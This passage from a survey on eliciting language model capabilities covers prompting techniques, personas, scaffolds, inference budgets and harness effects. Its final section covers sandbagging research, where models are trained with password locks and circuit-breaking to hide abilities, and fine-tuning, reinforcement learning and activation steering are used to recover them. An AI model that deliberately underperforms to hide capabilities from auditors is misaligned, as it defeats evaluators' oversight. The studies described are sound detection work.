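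The best-known ensembling technique is self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought for the same question and takes a majority vote on their answers. Self-criticism techniques have the model critique an answer it has already given. Self-Refine alternates between feedback and revision until it reaches a stopping point. Chain-of-Verification has the model write and answer checking questions before it gives a final answer.

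### Other languages, other media and agents

Schulhoff and colleagues put techniques for languages other than English in a separate branch. The simplest is to translate the question into English first. Even when the question isn't translated, English instructions often work better, probably because English dominates the training data. The best choice varies with the task and the model, however. Another technique is to have the model reason in several languages and combine the results.

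The branch for other media covers images, audio, video and 3D objects. In paired-image prompting, the prompt shows a picture before and after some change, and the model has to make the same change to a new picture. Chain-of-Images prompts the model to think "image by image" and produce drawings as intermediate steps. The branch for agents covers prompts that have a model call tools, run code, retrieve documents or act in an environment.

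Many techniques in the first two branches repeat the text techniques. For example, paired images are few-shot examples, and the multilingual technique that combines answers is a form of self-consistency. Language and medium are separate properties of a stimulus, since an evaluator can ask a step-by-step question in Bengali about a photograph.

### Where the families overlap

Schulhoff and colleagues say that some techniques fit several families and that they put each one where it seemed most relevant. They list Plan-and-Solve, which asks for a plan and then a step-by-step solution, under decomposition, but in their own experiment they used it as one of three phrases for zero-shot chain of thought. Program-of-Thoughts, in which the model writes code and an interpreter runs it, is also under decomposition, while Program-aided Language Model, which does nearly the same thing, is in the branch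 for agents. Complexity-based prompting uses worked examples, written reasoning and a majority vote, so it would fit in three families.

These overlaps arise because the families are defined by different criteria. Zero-shot and few-shot are mutually exclusive, since a prompt either has solved examples or it doesn't. The other four are procedures that an evaluator can use with or without examples. For example, a prompt that adds "Let's think step by step" to a question, with no solved examples, is both zero-shot and thought generation.

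For an evaluator, it is more useful to ask which part of the test a technique changes:

| Family | Prompt | Calls to the model | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | New instructions | Usually one | Taken from the response |
| Few-shot | Added examples | Usually one | Taken from the response |
| Thought generation | A request for reasoning, or examples of it | Usually one | Taken from the end of the reasoning |
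| Decomposition | A request to split the problem | Often one for each part | Built up from the parts |
| Ensembling | May stay the same | Several | Chosen by a vote or another rule |
| Self-criticism | Includes the model's earlier answer | At least two | The revised answer |

Self-consistency needs no change in the stimulus at all. It draws several responses and adds a rule for choosing among them. The vote estimates which answer is most probable across all the chains of thought the model might write. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p. The chance that at least two of three independent samples are right is

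p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.6 this is 0.648, and for p = 0.4 it is 0.352. Voting helps when the right answer is the more common one and hurts when it isn't. With many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. A score with voting therefore measures whether the right answer is the model's most frequent one.

Self-Calibration changes the response type by prompting the model to judge whether its earlier answer is correct, which records its confidence. Skeleton-of-Thought has the model outline an answer and then fill in the parts in parallel, mainly to save time, so an evaluator looking for the most a model can do would have little reason to use it.

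### "Let's think step by step"

In early work on chain of thought, researchers gave models solved problems with the reasoning written out. They did not report how the models did with no examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". They called the model twice. The first prompt contained the question and the sentence, and the second added the model's reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to obtain an answer that software could read.

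On OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the results for two sets of arithmetic word problems were:

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight solved examples | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with written reasoning | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The single sentence did far better than eight ordinary examples, but not as well as examples with reasoning. With it, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM went from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K, and adding self-consistency raised the score to 70.1%. For an evaluator who had asked PaLM each question plainly, the elicitation gap would have been at least 57.6 points.

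The sentence made little difference on easier arithmetic, where one step is often enough, and it lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the effect depended on how Kojima and colleagues obtained the final answer. Accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with a closing phrase fitted to the answer format, but fell from 54.3% to 52.3% with the plain "The answer is". Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7% probably reflects unusable answers, and the rise to 54.8% probably came from more readable output rather than better reasoning.

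Anyone with access to a model in 2021 could have typed this sentence, but a list of the techniques published by then would not have included it or shown that it was missing.

### How the effect faded

The sentence lost this advantage on later models. The Prompt Report tested six techniques with GPT-3.5 on 2,800 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. Zero-shot chain of thought did worse than a plain question, and few-shot chain of thought did best. The scoring may explain some of the drop, since it looked for patterns such as a single capital letter in brackets, which a long discussion of all four options could easily fail to match.

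Reasoning itself also seemed to hurt performance on some tasks. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings with those of people. When asked to think step by step, the model sometimes gave no reasoning or gave it after the rating. A firmer instruction got it to reason first, but its ratings still matched people's less closely than they did without reasoning.

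Developers have since trained reasoning models to write out their steps without being asked, and *Semantic Deception* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's V3 does this too, although it is not a reasoning model. For such models, comparing a prompt that requests reasoning with one that doesn't no longer measures how much reasoning helps. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that chain of thought once worked only in very large models, but that the required size is falling as developers fine-tune for it. The classification still has the same entry for the technique, even though its effect has changed with each generation of models.

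Smaller changes of wording are also hard to generalise from. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the first in a series from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, neither of which is a reasoning model. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at doctoral level. Each model received every question 100 times under each of four prompts. One prompt began with "Please answer" and another with "I order you to answer".

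On single questions, GPT-4o was right as much as 61 percentage points more often with "Please" and 63 points more often with "I order". These are the most extreme of 198 questions, but gaps that large are far beyond chance with 100 attempts each. Nearly all the differences disappeared over the whole test. An evaluator who picked the better wording for each question would get a higher score, but would need to know the right answer to pick it, and the better wording for one question is little help in choosing the wording for the next.

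Instructions about the answer format had a clearer effect, but only under a strict scoring rule. When a question counted as solved only if all 100 attempts were correct, removing the format instruction lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 12.1. There was no significant drop when a majority of correct attempts was enough. The instruction mainly made correct answers more consistent.

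### Expert personas and factual accuracy

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended giving a model a role, such as a world-class programmer. In *Playing Pretend*, the fourth Wharton report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether this improves factual answers. They used eight expert personas and three with little knowledge (a layperson, a young child and a toddler) on six models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini. The questions were those in GPQA Diamond and 300 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, and each model answered every question 25 times per prompt.

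No expert persona reliably helped on GPQA Diamond, even when its field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, no expert persona significantly improved scores for five of the six models, and nine declines were significant. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained 8.9 points with one persona. Personas with little knowledge often lowered scores, although the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's GPQA score by 9.8 points. With so many combinations of persona and model, a few odd results could arise by chance.

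Gemini 2.5 Flash also refused to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 attempts when its assigned expertise was in the wrong field, usually claiming to lack the relevant knowledge. An evaluator who counted these refusals as failures would be measuring how well the model plays a role.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, went further and reported that expert personas lower factual accuracy. They tested six models with twelve personas, eight of them experts and four defined by behaviour, such as a critic or a safety monitor. Each persona came in three lengths. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. These figures probably describe Qwen2.5-7B rather than an average, because that model's baseline in the full results is 71.7%.

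The loss in accuracy varied widely between models. With personas matched to the subject, Mistral-7B lost 1.4 points on MMLU and Llama-3.1-8B lost 22.1. On social science questions, Llama fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Refusals, unreadable answers or a tendency to choose one letter seem more likely causes than missing knowledge, which would not normally push a score that low. Hu and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall.

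They also tested two small models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. One, built on Qwen, fell from 55.7% to 36.0% on MMLU's science and technology questions when given matched expert personas. On MT-Bench, where another model rates written answers out of ten, every persona tended to improve both models' answers on reasoning, coding and science, whether or not its expertise was relevant. Hu and colleagues attributed this to the longer prompt. But the overall averages changed little, rising from 6.51 to 6.73 for one model and falling from 6.78 to 6.73 for the other.

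Personas did help with other things. A safety monitor persona raised a model's refusal rate for harmful requests on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%. The accuracy losses were measured on models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Basil and colleagues found mostly null results on larger commercial models. The two studies give no reason to expect an expert role to raise factual scores, but they don't establish that it lowers them for the strongest current models.

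Role prompting, as Schulhoff and colleagues define it, covers only roles given to the model. *Who's Asking?* (2025) gave personas to the user instead and found that sceptical, credulous and adversarial users all got less accurate answers on two factual tests.

### What a search of the literature leaves out

The six families contain only techniques that researchers have tried and published. Researchers who propose a technique usually report that it improved something, and a technique that made no difference is unlikely to get a name. Schulhoff and colleagues do not claim that the techniques work, and they warn that the techniques may not transfer to other models or problems.

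Other ways of dividing the same literature have the same limit. *A Survey on Prompting Techniques in LLMs* (2023) sorts prompts by their purpose and by whether people or programs write them, while *How to Ask the AI* (2026) organises them around the tasks of ordinary users. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) labels each prompt in a corpus as a command, a question or an indirect request, and as polite or not. Its categories include unfinished sentences and raw text with no request attached, which few researchers would propose as techniques, but the corpus still contains only what its users happened to write.

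Schulhoff and colleagues came across an unlisted technique by accident. In a case study, an experienced prompt writer spent about 20 hours improving a prompt that detected signs of suicidal crisis in online posts, and he accidentally pasted a background email into it twice. The best version scored 0.53 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, and removing the duplicate lowered the score to 0.45. Rerunning a prompt could change F1 by as much as 0.04, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the drop. A published technique called re-reading repeats the question on purpose, but nobody had suggested duplicating an email.

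Automated searches can find even stranger prompts. RLPrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to write prompts, often settles on ungrammatical nonsense. The literature lists this search method, but the most effective prompts it finds belong to no family that a person would have thought to define. A technique may be missing from the list because nobody has tried it, because someone tried it and found nothing to publish, or because it was outside the scope of the literature search.

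## Enhancements added after training, and what each is worth in compute

The Prompt Report excludes techniques that change a model's weights, and it has no common unit for comparing the ones it includes. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, cover a wider range of methods and try to measure them on one scale. They call these methods post-training enhancements, meaning techniques that improve a model after its expensive initial training, and sort them into five classes:

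| Class | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Outside programs that the model can call | Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools |
| Prompting | Text in the prompt | Solved examples with written reasoning |
| Scaffolding | A program that directs repeated calls to the model | LATS, an agent that tries actions, rates them and searches a tree of next steps |
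| Solution selection | Several candidate answers and a way to choose one | A verifier, a second model that rates 100 solutions to a maths problem |
| Data generation | More or better examples for fine-tuning | Orca, a small model fine-tuned on explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

Davidson and colleagues put few-shot examples and chain of thought in one class, although the Prompt Report treats them as separate families, and they place majority voting under solution selection. They acknowledge that their classes often overlap. LATS, for example, also generates many candidates and chooses among them.

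Some of these enhancements go beyond elicitation. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning PaLM on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, using about a tenth as much compute as PaLM's original training. Minerva probably learned some of its mathematics from those papers.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten more points on a maths test may be harder to get than ten more points on a general knowledge test. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into training compute, the amount of calculation spent on training a model. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with the enhancement. Then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, is:

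CEG = C′ / C

Both figures assume that developers spend their compute as efficiently as possible.

Suppose that models without the enhancement score 40% when trained with 10²² operations, 50% with 10²³ and 60% with 10²⁴. Each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points, so the curve is:

score(C) = 40 + 10 × log₁₀(C / 10²²)

Now suppose that an enhancement raises the middle model from 50% to 57%. Without it, a score of 57% would take 10²³·⁷ operations, or about 5 × 10²³. The CEG is therefore about 5. More generally, if an enhancement adds Δ points and each tenfold increase in compute adds m points:

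CEG = 10^(Δ / m)

The result is very sensitive to m. If a tenfold increase in compute added only two points, the same seven-point improvement would have a CEG of about 3,200. A very high CEG may therefore show only that more training hardly helps on that test. If the curve levelled off below 57%, the CEG would be undefined. The same problem arises when a scaffold lets a model do something that a bare model cannot attempt, such as playing Minecraft, so Davidson and colleagues give no estimate for many scaffolds.

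Most of these figures are lower bounds, which require comparing only two models. For example, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on some tests, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. On those tests, the tools were worth more than a roughly 20-fold increase in training compute.

### The estimates from 2023

| Example | Test | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
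|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Facts, maths and dates | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought | Several reasoning tests | Over 9 | None | Up to 10 times |
| LATS | HumanEval, a programming test | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier | Maths word problems | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Orca | A range of tests | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and fine-tuning for them typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. But an enhancement that saved training compute could greatly increase the compute needed to answer each question. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters beat a fine-tuned one with 175 billion, but writing and rating 100 solutions took 200 calls. One call to the large model uses roughly 29 times as much compute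 as one call to the small model, so the 200 small calls used about seven times as much as a single large one.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and used one published paper for each enhancement. Their estimates are biased upward because they usually kept the highest compute-equivalent gain they could find on each benchmark, and because researchers tend to publish comparisons that make their method look good. The gains can also be limited to certain tasks. Toolformer, for example, did not translate significantly better even though one of its tools was a translation system.

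Some estimates depend on very little data. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, LATS scored 71 and a simpler agent scored 32. The slope used to convert this gap into compute came from two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 15 points apart and differed by an assumed factor of ten in training compute. This gives a CEG of 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the two models had scored 20 points apart, the estimate would have been about 90.

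The estimate for chain of thought fell when Davidson and colleagues checked it against other models. The original estimate used PaLM, whose largest version had too little training for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. With a different family of models, the compute-equivalent gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests. On an eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the estimate was meaningless. These tests also involved less mathematics, so PaLM's training explains only part of the difference.

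The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a panel of experts for policymakers, states that 16 enhancement methods generally improved capabilities about as much as five times more pre-training resources would. It doesn't mention that each estimate came from particular benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues had warned that an enhancement with a CEG of 5 on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times the training compute.

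The survey would be hard to repeat on current models. Many have reasoning and tool use built in, so a version without them may not exist outside the company that made the model. Much of the later work compares scaffolds or inference budgets directly and reports scores without converting them into training compute.

### What METR found with agents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, gave a series of agents 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, server repair and questions that required web research (METR, 2024). Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and performance had levelled off by that point.

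| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simple scaffold | 5 ± 2% |
| GPT-4 as released in June 2023, same scaffold | 30 ± 6% |
| The same release with METR's best scaffold | 38 ± 6% |

OpenAI's post-training accounts for the rise from 5% to 30%, about as much as METR's best agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's own work added another eight points, which was not statistically significant. It included better prompts, more tools and a reward model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that chose among eight possible actions at every step.

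METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once the developer has fine-tuned the model well for such work. But it spent only a day or two prompting the base model, so some of the 25-point rise may reflect poor elicitation of that model. It also chose some groups of tasks because a similar agent had already succeeded at a few of them, which may exaggerate the differences. However, METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's interface, and full access to the weights might have produced larger gains.

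Scaffolds can also reduce performance. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether commercial coding scaffolds do better than plain ones. It measured time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared each with one of its own general scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. Neither difference was significant.

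Part of the explanation may be that Codex and Claude Code are designed for a person to check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering more help, even though there was no user. METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens, and quadrupling that budget in Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result.

### Larger inference budgets

Other evaluators have found large gains from letting a model work for longer. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company, reported tests of recent models on private cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary so that the model can continue. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10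 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size cost twice as much as the one before. A single run was cheap, averaging around $10 and always under $60, but running many tasks several times each was expensive.

A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, estimated how time horizons change with token budget, this time for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the estimated horizon on cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The gap between them grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours, although both horizons grew by a similar proportion. AISI also found that progress among models released over the past year looked about 60%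 steeper at the larger budget.

More tokens did not help on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within the usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked more closely at how models used the extra compute. In the main experiment, six models attempted five benchmarks with up to 999 submissions per attempt. In one condition the model learned whether each submission was correct, and in the other only that the scaffold had saved it. Repeated submission improved performance on all five benchmarks. Correctness feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test.

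A score achieved with correctness feedback includes help that many users would not have. Programmers can often get this feedback by running a test, but people asking expert questions usually have no marking scheme. McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst where the model had to build on earlier work in a persistent environment. They recommend that evaluators plot scores against inference compute and state exactly what the model could do with its budget.

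### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September 2026 a change of harness moved one model's score from 62.7% to nearly 100%. The test was ARC-AGI-3, in which a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

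| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings. The harnesses differ by 35.9 points at maximum effort and by 45.1 points at high effort. The better score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

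With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction for long conversations. OpenAI had criticized the standard arrangement two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and cut the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

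Both comparisons changed the two settings together, so they can't show how much each one contributed. In the no-reasoning setting, Astra's scores on the harnesses still differ by 61.5 points. If that setting really turns off hidden reasoning, there should be little of it to preserve, so compaction, or some other difference in how the harnesses handle a game's history, may explain most of the gap.

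ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one to compare across developers because every model gets the same minimal interface. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model has to decide what to remember. The Provider Adapter score measures a model's performance with its developer's own context-management features. If each company brought its own adapter, differences in scores would reflect the adapters as well as the models.

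OpenAI argues that evaluations should use the retained reasoning and compaction that its products use. That is right for measuring what those products can do. A limit of the Standard harness is that a model trained with its past reasoning available may lose more under it than one trained to keep good notes, so the same harness can leave different models with different elicitation gaps. Astra's gap under the Standard harness was at least 37.2 points.

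Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the latter came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

A harness can also hide differences between models. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. The claim deserves some caution because the company is describing its own product. If it holds up, two models that are more than 30 points apart on the Standard harness both score close to 100% with a more helpful one.

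### Do the gains add up?

On the earlier made-up curve, an enhancement that adds seven points has a CEG of 5.0, and one that adds four has a CEG of 2.5. If the two together add eleven points, their combined CEG is 12.6, the product of the two unrounded CEGs. When point gains add up, their CEGs multiply, as long as the curve keeps the same slope.

Enhancements that fix the same mistakes will add less than that. Suppose the model scores 50% with neither enhancement, 57% with the first, 54% with the second and 58% with both. The interaction is:

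58 − 57 − 54 + 50 = −3

The combination adds eight points instead of eleven, and its CEG is 6.3. Davidson and colleagues suspect that such diminishing returns are common on any one task, because multiplying the individual estimates would soon give implausibly large totals. They found few studies that tested enhancements both separately and together.

The largest lower bound is an estimated CEG of over 3,900 for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, based on how often people preferred its answers. This figure is the product of a factor of 30 for fine-tuning on human demonstrations and a factor of 130 for reinforcement learning from human preferences. The multiplication is valid only if the demonstrations would help a model with 130 times the compute just as much.

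Minerva's results show that the gain from combining enhancements can depend heavily on the test. On MATH, a set of competition problems, fine-tuning alone has an estimated compute-equivalent gain of 1,700, and adding majority voting raises the estimate to 1,200,000. On the easier GSM8K problems, voting raises it only from 5 to 6. Davidson and colleagues find some of these estimates implausibly high and attribute this to the straight line used to calculate them.

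DeepMind added six enhancements to its programming system, AlphaCode, one at a time. With 1,000 candidate solutions per problem, the solve rate started at 6.7% and went to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the six steps lowered the score slightly. But DeepMind tested only one order, so the results can't show whether an enhancement that did nothing when added third would have helped if added first. METR's series of agents has the same limitation.

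Enhancements can also be worth more in combination. A model that can read only 200,000 tokens at a time gets limited use from a budget of 50 million unless the scaffold also summarises earlier text, which is called compaction. Compaction doesn't help on tasks that fit easily within the 200,000-token limit.

### What a scaffolded score says about the model

A scaffolded score measures the model and scaffold together, but an evaluator can still learn about the model by swapping it for another and keeping the scaffold fixed. When METR put GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in the same elaborate scaffold, GPT-4 did much better, which the scaffold alone can't explain. But the choice of scaffold can favour one model. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with a simple ReAct scaffold, while GPT-5 does better with Triframe, which generates and rates several actions at every step.

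Sometimes much of a scaffolded model's performance comes from the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. The best scaffolds turned regularities in the benchmark into explicit procedures, and some parts of them used fixed rules to solve problems once GPT-5.4-mini had extracted the relevant facts. Scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself helped less, so much of the improvement came from the stronger models that wrote the scaffolds. That improvement might disappear on a test without the same regularities.

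Training a model to work without its scaffold is one way to check which capabilities belong to the model itself. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) did this with "student" models that learned from scaffolded "teachers". Students of the same size performed worse than their teachers, but larger students, longer chains of thought and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper explains this with a result from complexity theory that relies on an unproven but widely believed assumption. According to this result, a scaffold that carries out a search can solve problems that no model of this kind can solve with only a short chain of thought. On such problems, the scaffold supplies computation that the model could not do in a short answer, however well the evaluator worded the prompt.

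This distinction matters less when evaluators are looking for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker can use the whole system. In its guidelines, METR therefore aims for a score it considers reachable with a plausible amount of enhancement. Davidson and colleagues add that someone may find better enhancements after the evaluation, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a new model. They recommend a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches the level of concern. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, a model passed a task if it succeeded in just 10% of its attempts.

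## Tests on models with deliberately hidden capabilities

Comparing two scaffolds shows which one gets more out of a model, but not how much both miss, because nobody knows the best score an ordinary model can reach. Researchers therefore make models whose best score they do know. They take a model that can do a task, train it to do the task badly in most circumstances, and measure how much of the ability an elicitation method recovers. They call such a model a model organism because they deliberately give it a trait in order to study it.

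Many of these experiments study sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A developer could train a model to hide dangerous abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. A future model might also sandbag without being trained to, for example to appear safer than it is.

### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform well. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself. For translating French words, it can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't contain a French-English dictionary. A capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works.

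To build a password-locked model, they trained it on two versions of every problem x:

x → a weak model's answer

password + x + password → a strong model's answer

For programming, the locked model was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and the weak answers came from Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion. The weak model had first learned to imitate the strong one, so that its answers were at least real attempts. The score with the password then shows what the locked model can do, and an elicitation method has to get there without the password. Later studies report the share of the difference that a method recovers:

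recovery = (score with the method − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 25% when locked and 85% with the password, a method that raises the locked score to 70% recovers 75% of the gap. Recovery exceeds 100% if the method raises the score above 85%.

### What fine-tuning recovers

Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning needs very little data when the demonstrations are good. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and competition mathematics, a single correct demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU's multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

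Poor demonstrations were a bigger problem than scarce ones. When the demonstrations came from the weaker Llama 7B, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below its own score with the password, however many demonstrations it received. Greenblatt and colleagues say this result weakens what one can conclude from tests like Anthropic's in 2024, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to check for dangerous abilities.

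They also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to grade answers but doesn't require demonstrations. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds of answering 640 problems and training on the best 64 answers. This recovered most of the programming ability. It did much worse on competition mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solves such problems, so there were few correct answers to reward. Combining reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations often reached high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

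*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial game in which a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test, and a blue team had to identify which ones underperformed. The red team trained those two to imitate a weaker model. Prompting did not reliably bring out their abilities, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from the relevant test restored full performance in both.

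The blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly after it was allowed to train them. Fine-tuning sometimes raised the scores of non-sandbagging models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. This ambiguity doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score is the better estimate either way.

Training on a different test was less dependable. One sandbagger, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, and a single worked answer to a science question also improved its hacking and raised its tic-tac-toe score to 100%. The other, Oak, underperformed only on the hacking test, and demonstrations from other tests did not improve its performance there. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that demonstrations from one locked subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password, but demonstrations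 from an unlocked subject helped little.

### The Elicitation Game

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij et al., 2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on the same hidden abilities. It used ordinary password-locked models and a new kind that adds circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal signals. In these new models, the signals in a band of layers move away from their original values when the password is absent. This was meant to make them resist elicitation better than a password lock alone.

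The models had to answer multiple-choice questions and write code. An early version of the work appeared at a workshop in 2024, and its abstract disagrees with the abstract of the 2025 paper about steering:

| Test | 2024 workshop abstract | 2025 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, multiple choice | Worked on both kinds of model | Worked on both kinds of model |
| Steering, multiple choice | Worked on both kinds of model | Failed |
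| Writing code | Prompting and steering fell short, especially on the circuit-broken model | Only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model |

Both abstracts report that combining techniques improves elicitation, and the later one recommends fine-tuning wherever possible. Neither gives recovery percentages or explains why the finding on steering changed. The two versions may have used different models, steering settings or scoring rules, and later experiments show that settings and scoring rules can change the conclusion about steering.

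### Why steering can fail and succeed on the same model

If h is the model's internal signal at some layer, v a direction of length 1 and α the size of the push, the usual kind of steering is:

h → h + αv

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, set the position along v to a chosen value t* instead:

h → h − (h·v)v + t*v

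The direction v is the model's average signal when it answered honestly minus its average signal when locked, and t* comes from the honest runs. In one small Qwen model, the locked state was at −28 along v and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached roughly +31, about 61% of the way, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero, another common technique, moves it only 29% of the way and so usually fails on this model.

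Le and colleagues think earlier steering failed because it never reached the unlocked value. That is plausible, but a large enough push in the same direction would also reach it, so the size of the push may have contributed to the failure as much as the formula did.

They tested eleven password-locked models on multiple-choice science questions. These are the average recoveries for four of them and the range for all eleven:

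| Model | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Setting to zero | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 102% | 34% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98% | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 101% | 0% |
| All eleven | 94–101% | 90–103% | 6–101% | 0–3% |

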